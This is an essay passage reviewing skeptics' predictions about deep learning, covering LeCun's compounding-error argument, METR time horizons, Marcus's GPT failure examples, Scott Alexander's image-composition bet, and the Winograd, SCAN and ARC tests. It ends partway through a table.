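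Hinton's hope for capsules failed. They worked well on small images such as handwritten digits but never displaced the standard designs. Convolutional networks did lose their dominance after 2020, but to transformers, which have even less geometry built in. The difficulty with viewpoints was real, but more data mostly overcame it. In 2021 OpenAI compared a standard convolutional network with CLIP, a model it had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, over 300 times as many as the ImageNet contest provided. Both got about 76% right on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places, the convolutional network got 33% and CLIP 72%. Hinton was right about the need for large amounts of data, but captions from the web made that data practical to collect. The warning itself was a question, so it can't be judged right or wrong.

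### Diminishing returns and the codebase test

Marcus opened his 2018 paper by quoting François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the Keras software for building neural networks. Chollet had written on December 18, 2017, that on most problems deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017".

Whether Chollet's remark was true even at the time depends on how one measures returns. The winning ImageNet error fell by 10.5 percentage points between 2011 and 2012, but by only 1.3 points between 2015 and 2017. Measured as a share of the remaining errors, the drops were closer, at 41% in one year and 37% in two. By 2017 there was hardly any error left to remove, and later gains in vision came on tasks the contest had never included, such as answering questions about a picture. Chollet named no measure, so his remark can't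 be judged true or false. Marcus cited it as a sign that deep learning was approaching a wall, and on that reading it was mistaken.

Chollet had made a much more exact claim that July in an essay, *The limitations of deep learning*. He described a deep network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations from one space of numbers to another. Such a chain can learn a mapping if the training examples cover the space densely, and it can handle new cases close to old ones, which Chollet called local generalization. He argued that reasoning requires something else, because people can plan for situations unlike any they have met.

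Chollet also wrote that even hundreds of thousands or millions of product descriptions, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, would not be enough to train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the codebase. He said no amount of data would be enough for any task that requires reasoning or long-term planning, and thought that more layers and more data would ease the problem only superficially.

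This prediction failed. Language models now write working programs from descriptions, and companies pay heavily for them to do it. Chollet's claim covered deep learning models in general, and these are still deep learning models, with smooth transformations throughout. He could argue in his defense that developers also trained them with rewards for code that passes tests, and let them run what they write. That is similar to the combination of networks and program search he had called for in a companion essay. Chollet later built a test called ARC to measure the flexibility he believed was missing.

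### Bengio on slow thinking

In December 2019 Bengio gave a talk called *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. In psychology, System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognizing a face, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking whose steps people can usually put into words. Bengio thought that deep learning had mastered much of System 1 but little of System 2, and that bigger networks and datasets alone would not change this.

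He wanted networks to learn deliberate reasoning too, and did not want the hybrid that Marcus was asking for. The new ingredients that would help were attention that selects a few ideas at a time, knowledge stored in reusable modules, variables that correspond to causes, and training that rewards quick adaptation when conditions change.

Deliberate reasoning did arrive with a new method. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which it trained with rewards to write a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speedup in several measures of capability at about the time such models came out, but cautioned that the speedup may be limited to areas such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and supply the reward.

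Bengio was broadly right about the approach. Slow, sequential reasoning in words is close to what he had described, and making it reliable required a change in training. He was less right about the components, since nobody needed to build in special modules or causal variables, apart from attention, which the transformer already had.

### LeCun's case for world models

In May 2022, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that scaling was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI because some fundamental concepts were still missing, in a list reproduced in the post *Human Level AI* (2022). He wrote that some of these concepts might be found soon, but that nobody knew how many there were, so nobody could say how long human-level AI would take.

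In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper dated June 27, 2022, LeCun proposed what researchers should do next to build machines that can plan and that learn as efficiently as people and animals do. His proposal centers on a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A machine with a good world model can try out plans internally and pick the one that achieves its goal.

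The reason for not simply scaling up language models is clearest in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview. A language model can put a probability on every next word only because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do that for the next frame of a video, which has too many possible versions, most of them differing in details that no one could predict. LeCun therefore wants a network that predicts an abstract summary of the next frame and leaves out the details. In his design, called JEPA, an encoder turns each frame into a summary and a predictor guesses the later summary from the earlier one. Training reduces

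‖ Predictor(Encoder(x)) − Encoder(y) ‖²,

where x is the earlier frame and y the later one. There is a trap in this, since an encoder that gives the same summary for every frame makes the error zero and learns nothing. Much of the research goes into preventing that.

LeCun's claim that scaling alone is not enough for human-level AI has held so far, because nobody has reached it that way. His proposal that a world model would get there remains untested, since nobody has reached human-level AI with one either.

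### The compounding-error formula

In 2023 LeCun went further and said that language models were doomed. They are autoregressive, which means that they write one token, add it to the text and compute the next token from the result. A thread of his, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, turns this into a formula. Think of all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that a token leaves the correct part. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e. If every token runs the same risk, independently of the others, two tokens both stay inside with probability (1 − e)², and an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

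P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Risk per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun granted that training could make e smaller but said it could never eliminate the problem. He argued that a real solution would require models that do not generate text autoregressively. In slides from a talk, LeCun (2024) called the flaw "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

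The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. As the table's diagonal shows, a model with a tenth of the risk can write ten times as much at the same reliability. The length at which half of all answers are still correct is about 0.69/e, which grows without limit as e falls. The "doomed" conclusion also requires e to stop falling early, and the formula gives no reason to believe that it will.

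The other trouble is with errors that a model can repair. A May 2026 analysis, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its assumptions that errors are independent and permanent. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24, writes 398, checks the result and corrects it to 408. It made a mistake, and its final answer is right. Let r be the chance, at each token after a mistake, that the model repairs it. Over a long text the share of the time that the model is on track settles at

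r / (r + e).

If e is 1 in 100 and r is 1 in 10, this comes to 91%, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. Some mistakes, though, cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

LeCun could reply that a token leaves the tree only when no continuation can save the answer. The formula then holds in a more general form, as the product of (1 − eᵢ) over all the tokens, each with its own risk eᵢ. But e is now the rate of fatal mistakes, which is much lower than the rate of ordinary ones and need not stay the same from one token to the next. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption.

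### How long a task models can finish

If errors compounded as the formula implies, models would fail mainly on long tasks. The evaluation group METR measures this with a time horizon, which it proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and times them. It then fits a curve of a model's success rate against that time, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Tasks must be coherent pieces of work, in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate one-hour math problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, but debugging a complex system would, if each fix revealed a new problem.

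GPT-4, the best model available when LeCun made the argument, had a horizon of about four minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks by November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon grew about 400-fold in under four years, although the tasks changed in between. If the text a model must write grows in proportion to the time a person needs for the task, the rate of fatal mistakes has also fallen about 400-fold, even though the models still write one token after another.

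METR's results can also be used to test whether the risk of error is the same everywhere. For GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts per task. If a single error rate applied to all the tasks, six attempts at one task would all end the same way at most about 7% of the time, but this happened on about two thirds of the tasks. Evidently some tasks contain a step that the model can't do, and whether a task has such a step matters more than the number of tokens.

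A constant error rate also implies that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, made before it corrected its fitting method, were 63 minutes and 14.5 hours. With a constant error rate, an 80% horizon of 63 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of a little over three hours. A constant risk per minute of work describes METR's later results badly, but in LeCun's favor, the philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that it described the first results reasonably well.

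ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

A bigger objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios put the horizon for in-house use at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. This gap supports one part of LeCun's argument, that training can't eliminate errors entirely.

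*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) does not support the formula. If OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, a constant error rate would mean they complete only 1% to 11% of tasks that take two to four hours. Udinmwen reports that they completed 46% of research tasks of that length without help. The agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference systems, so the type of work again made a large difference.

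LeCun's claim that the flaw could not be fixed without a major redesign was therefore wrong, unless post-training and long chains of thought count as a major redesign. He had meant giving up autoregressive generation, which neither of them does. His weaker claim, that training can reduce errors but not eliminate them, has held.

### LeCun's position in 2026

On October 23, 2023, LeCun (2023) wrote that the poor reasoning and planning of these models "will not be fixed by making them bigger and training them on more data". He was largely right on the strict reading of scaling, because although larger models did reason better, the speedup that Epoch AI measured came with a new kind of post-training. He was wrong on the loose reading, because large autoregressive networks now carry out software projects that require a good deal of reasoning and planning.

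In September 2025 LeCun was still telling a New York University seminar that autoregressive models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He was more measured in the interview with Manyika, by which time he was running a company called AMI Labs. He said he had been surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, after he had spent a decade trying to make it work for video. His main complaint in the interview was that a pure language model does not search for an answer. He accepts that systems that generate many candidates and rate them do search, but he considers this a very primitive form of search and no longer counts them as pure language models. He still expects machines to match people in every domain eventually, after "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

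That definition makes his view hard to refute, because any addition that improves planning also takes the system out of the category he is criticizing. In support, he says that developers must train a language model for all the situations it may meet, and that it produces nonsense on the rest. This claim is easier to check, and it is too strong as a general statement, since models complete tasks that METR keeps private.

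LeCun made one dated forecast. Notes on his May 2023 talk at Northeastern University, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), record a "bold prediction" that autoregressive language models would have a very short shelf life of about five years, or until about May 2028.

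## Failures found by questioning particular models

Many skeptics asked a model a question that most people could answer easily, published its absurd reply, and concluded that the model lacked something scaling would not supply. Anyone can check such an argument by asking the next model the same question, and by 2022 people were doing this and tallying the results.

### The photograph of Obama and the scale

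One of these examples predates any model that could have answered it. Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, published *The state of Computer Vision and AI* on October 22, 2012, the month of AlexNet's victory. It describes a photograph of a man weighing himself while President Obama, behind him, presses on the scale with one foot. Karpathy listed what a viewer has to know to find it funny: some of the people are reflections in mirrors, a foot on the scale makes the reading too high, the man can't see the foot, people are sensitive about their weight, and the bystanders are laughing because they know he is about to be confused.

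Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" next to this task. He disagreed with arguments that more images, video and perhaps text, plus a clever learning algorithm, would be enough. He thought that many crucial pieces were missing and that a computer might need a body and years of experience of the world. He also mistook the room for a hallway. It was a volleyball locker room, according to the caption in Eversberg (2024), *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*.

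Ten years later, DeepMind built a model using roughly the approach he had doubted. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) connected a vision network to the language model Chinchilla and trained the connecting layers on 43 million web pages, about two billion captioned images and 27 million short videos, none of it labeled for machine learning. A conversation with Flamingo about the Obama photograph circulated on Twitter, and ironbar (2022), in notes also titled *Flamingo*, counted it among several impressive conversations. Models in 2026 can explain the whole joke.

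Karpathy was wrong about the need for a body, since models learned from human writing how weighing scales work and how people feel about them. He was right that pieces were missing, since the transformer did not exist in 2012. His main conclusion, that the field was "very, very far" from the goal, can't be judged because he gave no date. The photograph is also a poor test now, because his post explains the joke step by step on the public web, where developers collect training data.

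### Two trophies and a glass of cranberry juice

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. Given two trophies on a table and one more, it wrote that there were five. Given four plates with one cookie on each, it counted 24 cookies. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that learning language from data alone, without built-in structure, had so far failed despite every advantage, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

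GPT-3 appeared that summer and no longer made many of these mistakes. In August Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a new set of mistakes in *MIT Technology Review*. In the best-known example, the prompt has you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a bad cold, and you are very thirsty. The prompt ends with "So you", and GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead."

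Grape juice is harmless, and Marcus and Davis took the reply as a sign that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They also noticed that the prompt makes grape juice sound like a poison. This suggests another explanation, because a pretrained model continues a text the way similar texts usually continue. A paragraph in which someone adds a liquid by accident, inspects it, can't smell it and is about to drink it reads like the start of a poisoning story. A model could have learned many facts about grape juice and still give a fatal ending a high probability. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to ask directly whether the mixture is dangerous.

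In March 2022, Marcus was still citing the cranberry example as evidence that GPT-3 could not reason about basic everyday phenomena, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. Three months later the blogger Scott Alexander gave the old prompts to the latest version of GPT-3 and published the results in *My Bet* on Astral Codex Ten. The new version continued the cranberry story with a sip to check whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly one marks. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar prompt alongside each one, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign of that.

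Some of the remaining errors came from how the prompts were worded. The new version completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus would count as wrong because most people in New Jersey speak English. But Americans seldom tell each other that they are fluent in English. When Alexander asked what someone from Trenton most likely speaks as a first language, the model answered English. A reader later told Marcus in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that then-current models handled every example in one group of his GPT-2 tests.

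Alexander credits size in his title, but the 2022 version differed from the original mainly because it had been trained further, including to follow instructions. OpenAI never said that it was larger. His rerun is good evidence that the errors went away, but weaker evidence of the cause.

#### What a single error can show

A published error proves that a model can make that error, but not that the error is common, because the tester chooses what to publish. Marcus and Davis posted their full list of prompts online, including many that GPT-3 had handled well, but readers remember the example about the glass of juice. If a model fails on one prompt in a hundred, someone who tries 300 prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake to publish, and will find three on average.

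Rerunning failed prompts introduces the opposite bias. A model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that failed once may succeed the next time. If the original GPT-3 could handle prompts of this kind half the time, rerunning six that had failed would produce about three successes even if the model had not improved. Alexander's 4.5 out of six is better than that, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be luck. It would be fairer to choose the prompts in advance, run each one many times on both models and publish all the results.

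An error also does not show whether it will last. To argue that it will, a skeptic has to explain why more training would not remove it. The cranberry juice error came with no such explanation, but Marcus's 1997 experiment with even numbers had one, because nothing in the training examples taught the network to switch on the last digit.

### The pushed table and the trick questions

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun asked listeners to imagine someone pushing a table with an object on it. Everybody knows that the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

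Within about a year, OpenAI's text-trained models were answering the question correctly. People constantly write about the rule's consequences, such as a vase that fell when somebody moved the sideboard or coffee that spilled when a passenger bumped the tray, even though LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone had written down the rule itself. A model predicts such sentences better if something in its parameters works like the rule. As with Pearl's causal questions, the text contained more about the world than LeCun had assumed.

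The models can't have learned the answer only from discussions of LeCun's interview, because the models of 2026 also answer correctly when the table is replaced with a cart and the object with a sleeping cat. LeCun's prediction failed completely, since he had said "never" and ruled out any amount of scaling. His wider view, that text leaves out much of what people know about physical things, could still be true of finer details, such as how hard one can push a particular vase before it tips over.

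Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, reported in *The Economist* in June 2022 that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. GPT-3 gave a record time for walking across the English Channel and a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt. Asked what fried eggs typically eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea.

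Within days, a user of the forum LessWrong put questions like Hofstadter's to GPT-3 again, after telling it to answer any nonsense question with "yo be real". GPT-3 then flagged Hofstadter's questions and still answered ordinary ones. The model could therefore often tell sense from nonsense, but did so only when the prompt called for it. Later post-training made models much more likely to object to a false premise, although they still invent facts in other situations.

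Hofstadter was describing GPT-3 as it was, in an article mainly about whether such networks are conscious, so he made no forecast that could be checked. But he later changed his mind about where the technology was heading. In a mid-2023 interview, after GPT-4's release, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected machines to surpass people soon, which he found terrifying. He still criticized some of what the models wrote, complaining in *The Atlantic* that July that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name sounded nothing like him.

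### The bet on image composition

One such dispute, over OpenAI's 2022 model DALL-E 2, had written terms, a deadline and a judge. DALL-E 2 drew pictures from descriptions. When Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew the right shapes and colors but mixed them up. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, compared it to a "bag-of-words model", one that ignores how words are arranged. The model lacked compositionality, which here means combining the parts as the description specifies.

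DALL-E 2's design partly explains the problem. It drew mainly from a single vector that summarized the whole picture, and such a vector can represent an astronaut, a fox and lipstick without clearly representing who is wearing the lipstick. Mooney had made the same complaint about sentences. Google's Imagen, announced in May 2022, instead used a language model to compute a separate vector for every token of the description, and gave all of these vectors to its image network. Its developers found that enlarging the language model improved the pictures more than enlarging the image network did.

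Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, probably within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100. On June 1, 2025, the best image model available would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts:

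- in stained glass, a woman in a library and, on her shoulder, a raven holding a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement. Because some models refused to draw people, robots could take their place.

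Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. He had obtained pictures from Imagen, with robots in place of people, and counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had professional labelers check the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The llama's bell wasn't clearly on its tail. In the basketball picture, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, the building didn't look much like a cathedral, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

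Believers in progress then repeated the mistake. On Metaculus, the community forecast for *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that Chen would judge the bet won by the end of 2023. In January 2024, Chen credited the best model with only two of the five prompts. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, later scored another model. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the bet ended in June 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly and Branwen agreed that Alexander had won.

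| Test | Model | Prompts solved (of 5) | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Parti | 2 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, or 1 | Alexander, or Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3, or 4 | Alexander, or the LessWrong post |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

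The terms were easier than they look. If a model draws a scene correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of ten pictures is right is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

At p = 7% this is 52%, so a model that got 93% of its pictures wrong would have had about an even chance of winning. This helps explain why people argued for so long about the earlier models. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, getting every scene right on the first try. A model that drew such scenes correctly half the time would do that only 3% of the time.

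GPT-4o passed a test Vitor had agreed to, so his prediction was wrong unless GPT-4o counts as human-level AI, which hardly anyone would say. Alexander won, but his guess that it would take a few months was also wrong. He had also expected the winner to be a larger model that was "otherwise basically no different", but GPT-4o generates images differently. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 start from random noise and remove it step by step, whereas GPT-4o builds a picture piece by piece with the same kind of network that writes its text.

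### Published prompts and fresh variants

Marcus replied the day after Alexander's announcement with *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, in which he accepted that Alexander had won but called the bet stupid. The five prompts had been public for three years, and a developer can train a model on any known problem without solving the general one. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, when pages that quote a prompt and discuss the right answer end up in the training data, or on purpose, when contractors write examples to fix a publicized mistake.

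Developers can search their training data for test items that were included by accident. Alayrac and colleagues searched 185 million training images for near-copies of pictures from six of their benchmarks and found 1,314 candidates, of which 125 were exact copies. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they have to write new prompts.

Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed all four times. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Alexander had also found a failure, in a picture of a fox that was supposed to wear lipstick, read a newspaper and carry both a basketball and a raven with a key.

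These prompts are new, but they are also harder than those in the bet. They combine more elements, and Marcus's require bodies unlike those in nearly every picture in a model's training data. A failure on them therefore can't show that the earlier success came from contamination. Testing for contamination requires a new prompt of about the same difficulty, and Marcus supplied one. He reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That prompt closely resembles those in the bet, so the result suggests that the model had learned something more general than the bet's five scenes.

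Contamination seems to have mattered more for verbal puzzles. In one well-known example, a farmer has to cross a river with a goat, in a boat that holds them both. The answer is to row across. In 2024 good models often replied with a series of crossings, which is the solution to the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. In April 2025 Kai Yan and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake systematically by changing a phrase in simple reasoning problems, many at elementary school level, so that the familiar solution no longer applied. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, lost as much as 60% of their performance on the changed versions.

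That supports Marcus's claim that a model can solve a known problem by reciting its solution, but it does not show that the models could only recite. Altered versions of famous problems are harder than other new problems because the remembered solution biases the model toward a particular wrong answer. Both models are also much less capable than the best models of 2026.

Marcus ended his reply with a new prediction that people would still easily find clear failures of compositionality at the end of 2027, because of limits built into language models. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour. But he did not say how short a search had to be to count as easy, or how often a model would have to fail.

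## Tests built to expose a limit

Besides collecting mistakes, some skeptics built tests, each with a fixed set of problems, a scoring rule and a reason to expect that learning from patterns would fail. Five of these tests, published between 2011 and 2022, cover pronouns, invented commands, visual puzzles, planning and a computer game. Neural networks did badly on all five at first, but their scores later rose to near the top on four. Whether these gains count against the skeptics depends on what caused them and on whether the tests measured the abilities their designers cared about.

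### Winograd schemas

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist who worked on representing knowledge in logic, proposed replacing the Turing test with questions about what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," and asks what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

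A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which the same pronoun refers to a different noun in each, and the tester picks one of the two at random. Any clue that both sentences share, such as which noun is closer to the pronoun, leads to the same answer for both, so a program that relies on it will be right half the time on average. The rules also excluded sentences that word association could solve. For example, a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" was not allowed, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

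Levesque and his collaborators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, thought a program would need common sense to answer the remaining questions. No result contradicted them for several years. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs got 58% at the only contest, in 2016. On the standard set of 273 sentences, one system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people.

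*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) notes that the 90.1% came from RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, after further training on pronoun questions. Online workers had been paid to write about 44,000 of these questions. Size also helped. GPT-2 got about 71% with no special training, and GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger, got 88%. OpenAI found 132 of the 273 test sentences in GPT-3's training text, but the model's accuracy was less than three points lower on a subset without this overlap.

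Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Morgenstern and Gary Marcus, concluded that the questions were easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. They said they had been mistaken to assume that a program would have to solve the problem the way people do. About 14% of the sentences could also be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

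Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one narrow problem without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. His prediction did fit the 2019 systems, which had been trained on thousands of similar questions, but it fit GPT-3 less well, because nobody had trained that model to resolve pronouns and it could also translate and summarize.

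The expectation that statistical learning would not pass the Winograd Schema Challenge was wrong, whatever the test measured. Kocijan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that better tests of common sense might involve answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Models now routinely do both, which is much stronger evidence of common sense than resolving the pronouns in the challenge.

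### SCAN and the word "jump"

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks could do the same. They invented a small language called SCAN with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which translates into exactly one sequence of actions:

- "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP
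- "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN
- "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP, four times over

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained 180 variants of the recurrent network, the standard design for translation before the transformer, and tested them on commands that were not in the training data.

| What the new commands required | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar parts in new combinations, chosen at random | 99.8% |
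| Combining "turn left" with other words after seeing it only alone | 90.3% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combining "jump" with other words after seeing it only alone | 1.2% |

The two results for single commands differ because the action LTURN also occurs in the translation of "walk left" and many other training commands, so the networks had seen how it combines with other actions. They had seen JUMP only by itself. They learned to combine it gradually from examples, where a person would have applied a rule at once. When Lake and Baroni added eight combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

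Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked the ability to extract systematic rules, but they didn't rule out that other networks could have it. They suggested several remedies, including building in more structure and training a network on many small languages so that it learns how to learn a new one. A 2018 reply, *Jump to better conclusions*, found that well-tuned networks did somewhat better, but warned that simple models could score well on some of the tests without combining meanings in any interesting way. A 2019 review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, still described the networks as generalizing by fuzzy similarity.

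In May 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google nearly solved the length test with a method called least-to-most prompting. The prompt shows the model how to break a command into shorter ones. For example, "jump around left twice" contains the shorter commands "jump left" and "jump around left". The model translates the shortest command first and adds each answer to the prompt before translating the next. With 14 worked translations, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family got 99.7% right. The same model got about 16% with ordinary worked examples or a standard chain of thought.

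The network was the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues had supplied the procedure for breaking commands into parts, which is much of what SCAN was meant to test, and the model had already learned from English what "jump" and "twice" mean. The result shows that a large network can reliably apply a rule it is given to new cases, which Lake and Baroni's networks could not do, but not that it can find the rule itself.

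In *Nature* in October 2023, Lake and Baroni reported training a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles in which the meanings of made-up words kept changing. The network learned to use new words in combinations about as well as people did, and it made almost no errors on SCAN's "jump" test. It still failed on sequences longer than those it had trained on. Lake and Baroni had proposed this kind of training in 2017 as one of several remedies. They were right that the network needed to be trained differently, though it did not need built-in symbols. SCAN is too easy to be a useful test of the models of 2026, which can write a short program to translate its commands.

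### ARC

François Chollet, who had predicted that no amount of data would teach a network to program, designed a test in which practice would help as little as possible. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a program that plays chess well after millions of games may not be very intelligent, because it needed so much experience.

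Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of visual puzzles on colored grids. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes one in which three pairs of grids each show a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to change a fourth grid in the same way. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains green outlines, and in the second, every area completely enclosed by an outline is yellow. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand, each with its own rule, and kept some of them secret.

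Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to handle ARC. He hoped the test would draw researchers toward program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits the examples. His assessment held for language models for years. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

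In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within a $10,000 cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, called this a genuine breakthrough and not just brute force in its announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The cheaper setting made six attempts at each puzzle and the expensive one made 1,024. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) gives a cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. At the same price per unit of computation, the expensive setting would have cost about $2,900 per puzzle, and ARC Prize later raised its cost estimate roughly tenfold.

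Over four years, larger models had raised the score by five percentage points. A new kind of post-training, combined with much more inference compute, raised it by at least 70. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes two very small networks that also did well, one with 7 million parameters that scored 45% and one with 76,000 that scored between 20% and 34%. Both were designed for such puzzles and can do little else, but they show that solving many of the puzzles does not require a large model.

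Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder versions, and models have caught up with each more quickly.

| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
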